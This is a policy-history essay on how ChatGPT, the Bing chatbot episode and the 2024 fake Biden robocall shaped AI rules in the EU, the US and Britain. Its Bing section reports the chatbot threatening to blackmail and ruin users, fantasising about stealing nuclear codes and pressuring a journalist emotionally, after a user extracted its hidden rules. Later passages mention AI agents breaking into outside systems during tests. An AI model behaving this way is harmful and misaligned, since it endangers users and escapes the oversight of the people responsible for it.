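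Software companies wanted to keep the duties on deployers, the businesses that put a system to a particular use. In an open letter published by the Business Software Alliance, an American trade group, ten European software associations called for general-purpose AI to stay outside the Act. The US government sent the EU an informal position paper saying that risk-management duties for every developer would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", since a developer may not know how customers use its system. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, took a similar position on 11 November 2022, and its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022) repeated it in December, proposing that developers instead cooperate with the companies that have to comply. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, also thought that broad rules for general-purpose AI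 contradicted the Act's risk-based approach.

Both sides had a point. Developers know how they trained a model and can change it, while deployers know whether it is helping to write a birthday card or to reject a loan application. This is a good argument for dividing the duties between them, but a weaker one for exempting developers, because only developers have most of the information that deployers lack.

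Alex Engler and Andrea Renda, writing for the Centre for European Policy Studies in 2022, recommended a third remedy, a voluntary code of conduct for developers of general-purpose models. They also recommended a full exemption for open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. Engler had warned that the Council's approach would burden the volunteers and researchers who offered an alternative to the largest companies. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, suggested exempting open-source developers only if they published the information that later users needed to comply.

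All three remedies had thus been proposed before ChatGPT launched, but the launch could still affect which of them prevailed.

### Parliament's response to ChatGPT

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced ChatGPT with an innocuous tweet, and early users reacted with "bemused delight", according to GZERO Media's *You say you want AI revolution?*. Within about two months the service had an estimated 100 million users. *Ask Me Anything!* (Bareis, 2026) traces the hype through company websites, statements by prominent technology figures and New York Times articles, and finds that those figures and a media frenzy reinforced each other.

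According to Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter's *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024), the popularity of general-purpose AI systems surprised EU legislators in 2023. This describes Parliament better than the Council. Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, had included no amendments on general-purpose AI in their draft report of April 2022. Parliament's committees planned to vote in early 2023, but the full Parliament did not adopt its position until 14 June, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions.

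By then the text included Article 28b, on "foundation models". PYMNTS's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* summarises the definition as models trained on broad data, designed to produce general outputs and adaptable to many tasks. Before releasing a model, developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. They would also have had to examine their data sources, test the model, document it and register it in an EU database. Developers of generative models, which produce text or images, would have had further duties, including safeguards against illegal content and a public summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) notes that these duties fell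 on the models' providers, not their users.

Parliament went further than the Council. It wrote developers' duties into the law itself instead of leaving them to a later Commission decision. The duties applied whether or not a model might be put to a high-risk use, and a developer could not avoid them by ruling out such uses in its instructions. They also covered open-source foundation models.

Parliament's change of position between April 2022 and June 2023 is the best evidence in this case that an event changed minds, but it is not conclusive. Parliament's legal affairs committee had already proposed limited duties for general-purpose developers in September 2022, and the Future of Life Institute had spent the year asking for stronger ones. ChatGPT may mainly have made more members willing to listen. The copyright summary looks more like a new idea, since the Council's general-purpose articles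 of November 2022 did not cover copyright. But image generators could also have inspired it, because Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion in August 2022.

### The November revolt and the December deal

In the October 2023 trilogues, the Commission suggested two tiers, with good practice such as documentation and testing for all foundation models and stricter evaluation for the most influential ones. A month later, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for these models. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) reported that they wanted codes of conduct with no penalties at first. According to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*, developers would publish technical information, intended uses and the results of bias studies, and the law would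 focus on systems and their uses.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) called this a U-turn made under pressure from the three countries' own AI companies. The best known were Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France, which was founded in April 2023, after ChatGPT had shown how valuable general-purpose models could be. ChatGPT's launch had made Parliament want stricter rules, but it had also given governments a young industry to protect.

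"U-turn" is a slight exaggeration. France had drafted the first duties for general-purpose developers, and all three governments had accepted a version of them in 2022. But that version covered systems that might have high-risk uses, and the governments still favoured regulating systems in the new paper. They reversed their position more clearly on enforcement, since the 2022 text contained legal obligations and the new paper would have delayed any penalties.

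Spain, then chairing the Council, tried to satisfy both sides. Its draft of 28 November, in the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". The final Act uses the new term for a model that can do many tasks and be built into many products. All developers would have to evaluate and document their models, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to assess and reduce large-scale dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. They could demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice. Spain assured the other governments that these were "only very limited obligations", but days before the final talks France, Germany and Italy still opposed its approach, according to Agence Europe's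 *Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise on foundation models*.

Negotiators nonetheless agreed in December to keep the two tiers. They lowered the computing threshold for systemic risk to a tenth of Spain's figure and exempted open-source models from most duties, but not those on copyright, training summaries or systemic risk. France continued to object that the threshold was too low and the copyright provision too broad, then gave way. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

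### Did ChatGPT make large technology companies more powerful?

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024) argue in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing* that ChatGPT's launch was a focusing event that further concentrated power in large technology companies. They add a technology stream to Kingdon's problems, policies and politics, and say these companies influence all four in their own interest. A company that controls a technology can fund research on its dangers, advise officials on which rules are workable and lobby the politicians who choose among them. The researchers' project poster at the National University of Singapore cites the companies' growing involvement in research and their spending on lobbying.

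The AI Act gives this argument mixed support. In 2022, the software industry's main request was to leave general-purpose AI out of the law. The Council rejected that request before ChatGPT's launch, and Parliament then proposed stricter duties than the Council's. The final Act covers general-purpose AI and allows the Commission to fine its developers directly, a poor result for companies that wanted the duties placed on their customers.

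Industry did better on the content of the duties. The final Act omits Parliament's requirement that developers of all foundation models reduce a wide range of risks before release, and most developers need only document their models and deal with copyright. Developers can also follow a code that they help to discuss, and no official has to approve a model before it goes on sale. These concessions benefit OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but that doesn't show that these companies caused them, since the most visible pressure came from governments promoting their smaller European rivals.

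A single law also would not disprove a general claim about companies' power, because officials may depend on a company's expertise and products even while they regulate it. *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2026) describes large technology companies as entrepreneurs that work across every stream, stage and field of policy. But Taeihagh says in NUS's *Big Tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules* that states are far from passive and that a public backlash can still stop these companies. The European negotiations fit this qualified view better than the idea that ChatGPT's launch simply gave the companies control.

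### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Ten thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about a month to perform 10^25 of them.

A common rule of thumb estimates the total from the size of the model and the amount of text:

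training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words on which it trains. The factor of 6 arises because, for each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to improve that prediction. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, just over half the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold.

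GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Its training took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, about a thirtieth of the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch, was probably below the threshold too, although OpenAI did not publish the corresponding figures. If so, the model would not have been automatically presumed to pose systemic risk, even though ChatGPT had alarmed legislators.

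Legislators chose computation because a developer can calculate it before release and an official can check it. It also tends to rise with a model's abilities. But it doesn't measure how people use the model, and better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computation. Spain's draft had therefore also counted a model as systemic if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. In the final Act, the number of business users is one of the criteria the Commission can use to designate a model below the threshold as systemic. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is an exception.

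The threshold has no obvious scientific basis. Spain's figure of 10^26 matched the reporting threshold in an executive order President Biden had signed a month earlier, and negotiators changed it by a factor of ten within days. Researchers had long used computation to compare models, but none of the 2022 proposals described above contained a computing threshold, so this part of the law appears to have come from the negotiations that followed ChatGPT.

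### How well the rules fit ChatGPT

People had several different complaints about ChatGPT, and the rules answer some of them better than others.

| Complaint | Main rule | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing but false answers | Developers describe the model's abilities and limits to companies building on it | It does not require answers to be correct |
| AI text passed off as a person's work | AI output carries marks that software can detect | A user can retype or paraphrase the text |
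| Training on copyrighted work | Developers adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content | It gives authors no new right to payment |
| Help with weapons or hacking | Developers of systemic-risk models assess and reduce these dangers | Smaller models are exempt unless the Commission designates them |
| Unfair decisions about jobs or loans | High-risk rules apply to these uses | They do not take effect until December 2027 |

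The rules address the copyright complaint fairly well, because rights holders can't object to the use of their work if they don't know about it. They address false answers poorly, though these were probably the fault that ordinary users met most often. The Act also requires chatbots to tell people that they are talking to a machine, a duty already in the Commission's 2021 proposal. This is useful for customer service lines, but ChatGPT's users already knew they were using a chatbot.

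If the Act had been in force in November 2022, OpenAI would have had more paperwork but could still have launched ChatGPT on the same day. Allowing the launch would be a weakness if the launch itself was the danger, but reasonable if the danger lay in particular uses, since delaying the whole product would also have denied it to people using it harmlessly. The paperwork is a heavier burden for small developers than for OpenAI, which is one reason for the open-source exemptions.

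### The code, the amendments and enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Independent experts had written the first draft of the code of practice, and about 1,000 companies, researchers and other interested parties then discussed it, according to IEU Monitoring (2024). The code turns short legal duties into specific tasks. For example, its eighth safety commitment requires a company to decide who oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work and who provides assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The Commission's help desk says that most of the developers concerned have signed the code and that technical discussions with them are its preferred way to check compliance.

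The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models and require changes. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

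A week before those powers began, the EU published amendments that delayed much of the original law. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that most high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The delay does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The EU is therefore enforcing rules that were absent from the 2021 proposal before the high-risk rules that were central to it. Someone unfairly rejected for a job by an AI system in 2026 gets little help from the high-risk rules, which were written to cover such cases.

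The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the general-purpose rules, also supervises AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). ChatGPT is one such system. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), Risto Uuk, who had campaigned for the rules in 2022, reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

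According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models. It has also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, after AI agents from both companies broke into outside organisations' systems during testing. In *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asked whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test.

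The doubt comes from an exemption for research. The Council's text of November 2022 excluded AI used solely for research and development, and Spain's draft a year later excluded work on a model before its release. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that some lawyers now argue this exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. But Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases to the public.

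## The Bing chatbot and the campaign against extinction risk

On 7 February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft opened a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, to a limited group of testers. It ran on a newer OpenAI model than ChatGPT. Microsoft's announcement described safeguards against harmful content and a plan to offer the chatbot to millions of people within weeks. By 17 February the chatbot had sent threats to several users and a declaration of love to a newspaper columnist, and Microsoft had limited conversations to five exchanges. That spring, hundreds of AI researchers and executives warned that AI could cause human extinction, and by November the American and British governments had acted on some of their concerns. The campaign's two best-known documents do not mention Bing, although the order of events makes the chatbot look like what started the campaign.

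### What the chatbot wrote

Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, got the chatbot to reveal its internal code name, Sydney, and what appeared to be its programmers' rules, and posted both on Twitter. Five days later he asked the chatbot what it knew about him. It correctly listed some public personal details and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* (2023) also reports that the chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar it could blackmail, hack and ruin him, and that the messages then disappeared. In another case it claimed, without evidence, to have spied on Microsoft employees through their webcams. According to WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'*, the chatbot compared the reporter Matt O'Brien to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin.

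The best-known conversation took place on 14 February and lasted two hours. Kevin Roose described it in the New York Times in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), and the newspaper also published the transcript. Roose introduced Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a personality that people hide, and asked the chatbot to describe its own and be "as unfiltered as possible". It replied that such a self would be tired of its rules and want to be free, powerful and alive. When Roose pressed further, it wrote about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear codes, and a safety filter apparently deleted the message.

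Roose had asked for those dark fantasies, but not for a declaration of love. About an hour into the conversation, the chatbot wrote that it was Sydney and was in love with him. It insisted that his marriage was unhappy and returned to the subject whenever he tried to change it. When Roose asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice and then went back to professing love.

The chatbot only wrote these messages and did not hack or blackmail anyone. Roose pointed out that it had no way to carry out its fantasies. He suggested that the model might have been imitating science fiction about seductive machines, or continuing in the mood set by his questions. Even so, he now worried less about chatbots making factual errors than about them learning to persuade people to do harmful things.

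### Three accounts of the problem

Safety advocates took the messages as evidence that companies could not control their models. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, told Time that "Sydney is a warning shot" and that such systems would eventually endanger humanity. Fox Business' *Microsoft AI chatbot threatens to expose personal info* reported that Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher known for work on existential risk, publicised von Hagen's exchange.

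Microsoft described a narrower fault in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the chatbot's first week. The company said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it sometimes copied the user's tone. It added that most users would never see this and that 71 percent of ratings for the AI's answers were positive.

Others blamed Microsoft's decision to release the chatbot. The programmer Willison (2023) wrote in *Bing* that it might be one of the most "hilariously inappropriate applications of AI" yet. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, accused Microsoft of going ahead despite earlier signs of trouble and forcing Google to abandon its caution.

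Microsoft's account suggested a quick remedy, and on 17 February the company limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. In its notice, also titled *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft wrote that the vast majority of users found their answers within five exchanges and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Four days later it raised the limits to six and 60, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*. The limits prevented conversations like Roose's but left the chatbot's behavior unexplained. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had told Roose that he did not know why the chatbot declared its love.

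The episode only partly met Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden, unusual and front-page news, and people could see that worse might follow. But the harm was slight and did not fall on any particular community, so no group of victims organised or demanded a law. After Microsoft limited the length of conversations, legislators had little left to investigate.

### A complaint from India

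Scott told Roose that problems like these would be "impossible to discover in the lab". However, a user in India may have encountered them eleven weeks before the launch. In a complaint posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, the user said that a chatbot called Sydney had become rude and had written "you are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, could not confirm that the messages were authentic, but they closely resembled those from February. A Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models.

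The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Microsoft had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in Bing in India during 2022 without clearance from the companies' joint safety board. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam's summary of the investigation, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests used GPT-4, then confirmed it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, adds that Altman did not tell OpenAI's board about the test. It is unclear whether the user who complained in November was talking to GPT-4 or to an older model.

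Microsoft (2023) had told the British government that the joint safety board began reviewing models before release in 2021, "well ahead of regulation", and that it had reviewed GPT-4. That may be true, since the board could have reviewed the model for its main release after missing the test in India. But if so, the companies already had a procedure for catching Bing's problems before they became public, and Microsoft had ignored it at least once.

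### The pause letter and the extinction statement

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had lobbied for stronger duties in the EU AI Act, published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to develop shared safety rules, while governments were to set up regulators, track large amounts of computing power and make companies liable for harm. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, as did Elon Musk and, later, tens of thousands of others.

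The letter does not mention Bing or Sydney. PBS described it as a response to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released on 14 March. Bing and GPT-4 are hard to separate, because Microsoft confirmed that day that the new Bing had already been running on GPT-4. The letter's complaint about an out-of-control race between laboratories would also have reminded many readers of Microsoft and Google. Still, the letter focuses on the power of future models, even though a misbehaving chatbot had been front-page news.

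Most of the letter's proposals were old, but publicly demanding a pause was fairly new. The institute's 2017 Asilomar principles had called on developers not to cut corners on safety while racing, but had not called on them to stop. In December 2022, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued in the essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people worried about AI had dismissed the idea too quickly. The essay appeared after ChatGPT but before the Bing chatbot. The events of that winter may therefore have changed some minds within the safety movement, mainly about what the public would tolerate.

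On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed it, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and executives from Microsoft. The statement didn't mention Bing, but it had no room for examples. It also didn't propose a policy, so people who wanted a pause could sign alongside people who were training new models.

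### What the companies asked the Senate for

A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rules for AI on 16 May. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, began by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. None of the opening statements in the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), mentions Bing or Sydney. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". The senators most often compared AI with social media, which several thought Congress had failed to regulate in time. *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), from Hawley's office, emphasised elections and companies' liability.

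Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman wanted a new agency to license models above a certain level of capability, safety tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits. Marcus wanted a safety review, like the one for new medicines, before any product reached a mass audience. He also wanted money for safety research and an agency that could recall products after release. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted disclosure of how models were trained and performed, with stricter rules for the riskiest uses. She opposed a new agency and preferred to build on existing regulators.

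Two of these positions were years old. IBM had published its proposal for "precision regulation" in January 2020, and Montgomery told the senators that it was "not a new position". Altman had written in 2015 that governments should regulate superhuman AI, inspect companies' progress and require safeguards. Blumenthal quoted a line from that year in which Altman called such AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Altman told the senators that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" only after Marcus pointed out that Altman had never named his worst fear. Altman signed the extinction statement two weeks later.

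Members of Congress had also begun calling for AI regulation before the Bing chatbot appeared. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for a federal AI agency in the New York Times on 23 January 2023, two weeks before the launch.

Bing is more likely to have influenced Marcus than any other witness. He had written about Sydney in February and told the committee that he had "moved towards policy in recent months" out of concern about the risks. But the examples in his opening statement involved other chatbots and more serious harm than Bing's insults to a journalist. One chatbot had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment, another seemed to have played a part in a suicide, and a third had coached a supposed 13-year-old on lying to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man.

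Altman also told the senators that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it. This was true of OpenAI's own release in March, but Bing's testers had been using a version of the model since February, and some people in India had been using one since the year before. According to GeekWire (2023), OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft did come up at the hearing.

Microsoft had its own proposals. Its president, Brad Smith, had called for "new rules of the road" in an essay published before the chatbot appeared, so it was not a response to the threats. The Decoder noted that the essay seemed at odds with the launch. Microsoft followed it in May with a five-point plan, which *India's AI Opportunity* (2023) later adapted for India. The Indian version, *Governing AI*, recommends government-led safety frameworks, access to AI for academics, and emergency brakes for AI that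 controls critical infrastructure. Those brakes would not have addressed the Bing chatbot's threats against a philosopher.

### Did talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Four AI ethics researchers, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, answered the pause letter on 31 March. The letter had cited their 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots", which warned that large language models repeat the biases of their training data and that people mistake fluent text for understanding. The paper also recommended documenting training data and weighing a model's costs before building it. In their reply, the researchers asked for laws that would require companies to disclose their data and models and would hold them responsible for what their products do.

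They objected that the letter treated AI as a powerful mind that might escape, which drew attention away from the companies building it. The exploitation of workers, the copying of artwork, fake media and the concentration of power were already harming people, and a pause on future models would not help any of them. Talk of extinction also makes a company's product seem more impressive, because it implies that the technology could be powerful enough to end the world. On this view, describing Sydney as an alien with secret wishes also mistook fluent text for a mind, and the sensible question was why Microsoft had released it.

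Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, replied that societies can manage several risks at once, and that ignoring present harms would be as reckless as focusing only on them. Some remedies address both present and future harms. Outside audits, liability and disclosure appeared in both the pause letter and the ethics researchers' demands.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, later tested part of the objection in survey experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about AI's existential risks made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence that the public can hold both concerns, but weaker evidence about governments, which have limited staff, hold few summits, and may have to leave out one group to include another.

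### The executive order, the summit and the institutes

The White House began with voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, which promised in July 2023 to test their models internally and externally before release and to share information about risks. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that addressed concerns on both sides of the debate. It required developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about the training, their security and the results of their safety tests. Other parts dealt with discrimination, workers, privacy and the labelling of AI-generated content. The order therefore offers little support for the view that concern about extinction displaced all other concerns about AI.

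Here too, other influences are easier to document than Bing. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, heard about voice cloning, and watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI.

The British summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, fits the ethics researchers' complaint better. It concentrated on the most capable models, and more than 100 unions, charities and academics protested that it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration recognising AI's potential to cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test advanced models. Several companies agreed to cooperate with government testing, though no law required them to.

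The institutes also built on an earlier proposal. In August 2021 Jess Whittlestone, a policy researcher, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a paper urging governments to build their own capacity to measure and monitor AI systems. Governments suddenly had a reason to fund that capacity in 2023.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The British and American institutes continued under new names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more emphasis on national security and competitiveness.

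### Was the window too small?

Seven weeks before the repeal, Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the German think tank KIRA, argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that safety advocates had attempted too much. In his view, ChatGPT had opened a policy window before the most dangerous capabilities existed, so advocates had to describe future disasters vividly to win support for strict rules. When the disasters did not promptly arrive, officials trusted the advocates less. He gave warnings about AI-designed pathogens as an example. The rules also imposed burdens such as paperwork immediately, while their benefits lay in the future and would be invisible if the rules worked.

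Leicht also complained that European safety advocates had to defend the whole AI Act to save the parts they cared about, and so inherited its unpopularity with industry and the right. In California, safety advocates backed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. Leicht argued that the campaign against the bill created an organised opposition ready for the next one. Leicht thought advocates should have concentrated on the safety institutes, which faced less resistance, built up expertise and could speak with authority when the next policy window opened.

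The warning about Biden's order proved correct, but the repeal was not hard to predict, since the Republican platform had promised it. The institutes' survival is stronger evidence for Leicht's argument. Both outlasted a change of government, and the American one also outlasted Biden's order. But an institute without legal powers depends on companies' cooperation, and the next minister can change its purpose. CAISI's change of name shows that a modest goal did not keep it entirely out of politics.

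Events in California count against Leicht. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to recommend an alternative, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, which drew on their work. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The failed bill served as an early draft, like the oil bills that Jones's committee reused. Leicht could reply that SB 53 is far weaker than SB 1047, and that opponents did regroup, raising large sums in 2025 to fight state AI laws.

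The charge that advocates cried wolf has also held up only in part. In 2024 Leicht wrote that systems that could assist large cyberattacks or escape their users "do not yet exist". By the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. Advocates who raised the subject in 2023 were about three years early, which is not long in legislation, and the European rules they had supported were in force when the break-ins happened. Leicht conceded that the case for patience assumes dangers will grow smoothly enough to provide later warnings. Someone who expects a sudden jump in danger would have been right to push for every measure they wanted in 2023.

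### Which rule would have helped with Bing?

The most ambitious proposals of 2023 would have done the least about the chatbot that had frightened people in February.

| Proposal | Would it have covered Bing's launch? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | No. It applied to models more powerful than GPT-4, which Bing used | No leading laboratory stopped |
| Altman's licensing agency | Doubtful. Altman intended it for more powerful systems, but also suggested the ability to manipulate people as a threshold | Congress did not create it |
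| Marcus's review and recall powers | Yes for a launch to millions, perhaps not for a limited preview | Congress did not enact them |
| IBM's rules for risky uses | Only in part. Users already knew that they were talking to AI | Congress did not enact them |
| Disclosure of data and models | Indirectly, by helping outsiders to study the fault | The EU adopted a limited version |
| Companies' voluntary testing | Yes, if the tests included long, emotional conversations | Seven companies promised it in July 2023 |
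| Reporting under Biden's order | Probably not. Outside estimates put GPT-4 below the threshold | Trump revoked it |

The most fitting remedy is testing before release, with somebody outside the product team able to delay the launch. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published in October 2022, had already recommended testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards, but it was not binding. A suitable test could have been as simple as arguing with the chatbot for an hour, asking about its feelings and then trying to change the subject. Lazar, whom the chatbot had threatened, observed in a post preserved by the AI Incident Database that ChatGPT had mostly avoided scandals of this kind, so a company could evidently do better with the methods of the time.

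Microsoft had a reasonable counter-argument, that a limited preview is itself a test and that thousands of users will try things no laboratory would think of. Altman defended gradual release to the Senate on similar grounds. The preview exposed the fault before millions of people had access, and Microsoft fixed it in days. A licensing process lasting months would have been a disproportionate way to prevent some alarming messages, and would have delayed a search tool that most testers liked. But gradual release works only if the company acts on what users report, and the complaint from India apparently made no difference to the launch. A duty to investigate such complaints before expanding a service would have been a small burden and would have suited this case at least as well as a licence.

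China came closest to requiring testing before release. Its rules on generative AI, in force from August 2023, require a security assessment for public services capable of influencing opinion. Chinese regulators were mainly concerned with political and unlawful content, so a chatbot that professed love to a user might still have passed. In Britain and the United States, testing before release remained voluntary in 2023, and their AI safety institutes prioritized dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons over how a chatbot treats someone in a long conversation.

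## The fake Biden robocall and election deepfake laws

On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of Democratic voters received a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It urged them to "save your vote for the November election", although voting in a primary doesn't affect a person's right to vote in November. The call was a deepfake, a realistic synthetic or altered recording or image of a real person. Unlike the Bing chatbot's threats, it fully met Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden and unusual, it wronged an identifiable group of voters, and officials and the public heard about it within a day. The consultant behind the call later said that he had staged it to get AI regulated.

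### How Kramer made the call and investigators traced it

Steve Kramer, whose firm specialised in getting out the vote, wrote the robocall script himself and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. In its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, reconstructed the rest from emails and texts. At 8:57 on Saturday morning, Kramer emailed the script to an acquaintance, the New Orleans street magician Paul Carpenter. Carpenter used ElevenLabs' voice-cloning software and returned two versions 76 minutes later, for $150. Kramer said the whole operation cost about $500.

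Kramer sent the recording to a telemarketing firm, Voice Broadcasting, with a list of likely Democratic voters. He told the firm to spoof the caller ID so that it showed the phone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Sullivan was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden, who was not on the ballot. The firm placed 9,581 calls, the last at 7:12 p.m., and Kramer says they went to 5,000 people.

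Confused recipients began phoning Sullivan that evening, and she reported the robocalls to the state attorney general's office the next morning. An industry group that traces illegal calls back through the phone network identified Lingo Telecom as the company that had put many of the calls onto the network. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation, which shared owners with Voice Broadcasting. According to the FCC, Life named Kramer in a subpoena response dated 7 February. Investigators therefore seem to have had Kramer's name about two weeks before the public learned it on 23 February, when Carpenter told his story to NBC News. The tracing relied on ordinary phone records, so it would have worked equally well on a call by a human impersonator.

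### Did Kramer create a focusing event on purpose?

Kramer told the Associated Press in *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden* (Ramer, 2024) that he had worried since the 2022 midterm elections about campaigns misusing AI, had lost patience with regulators and had made a New Year's resolution to do something. He chose the Sunday before the primary because even people who ignored politics would be watching. He estimated that $500 had produced $5 million worth of news coverage.

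Kramer's choice of phone number gives this account some support. He told investigators that he picked Sullivan partly for her media contacts and expected her to make the calls public. Somebody who only wanted to keep voters at home would have had little reason to direct complaints to the person best placed to expose him. But he also said that people are more likely to answer a call from their own state, and a number linked to Biden's supporters made the message more believable.

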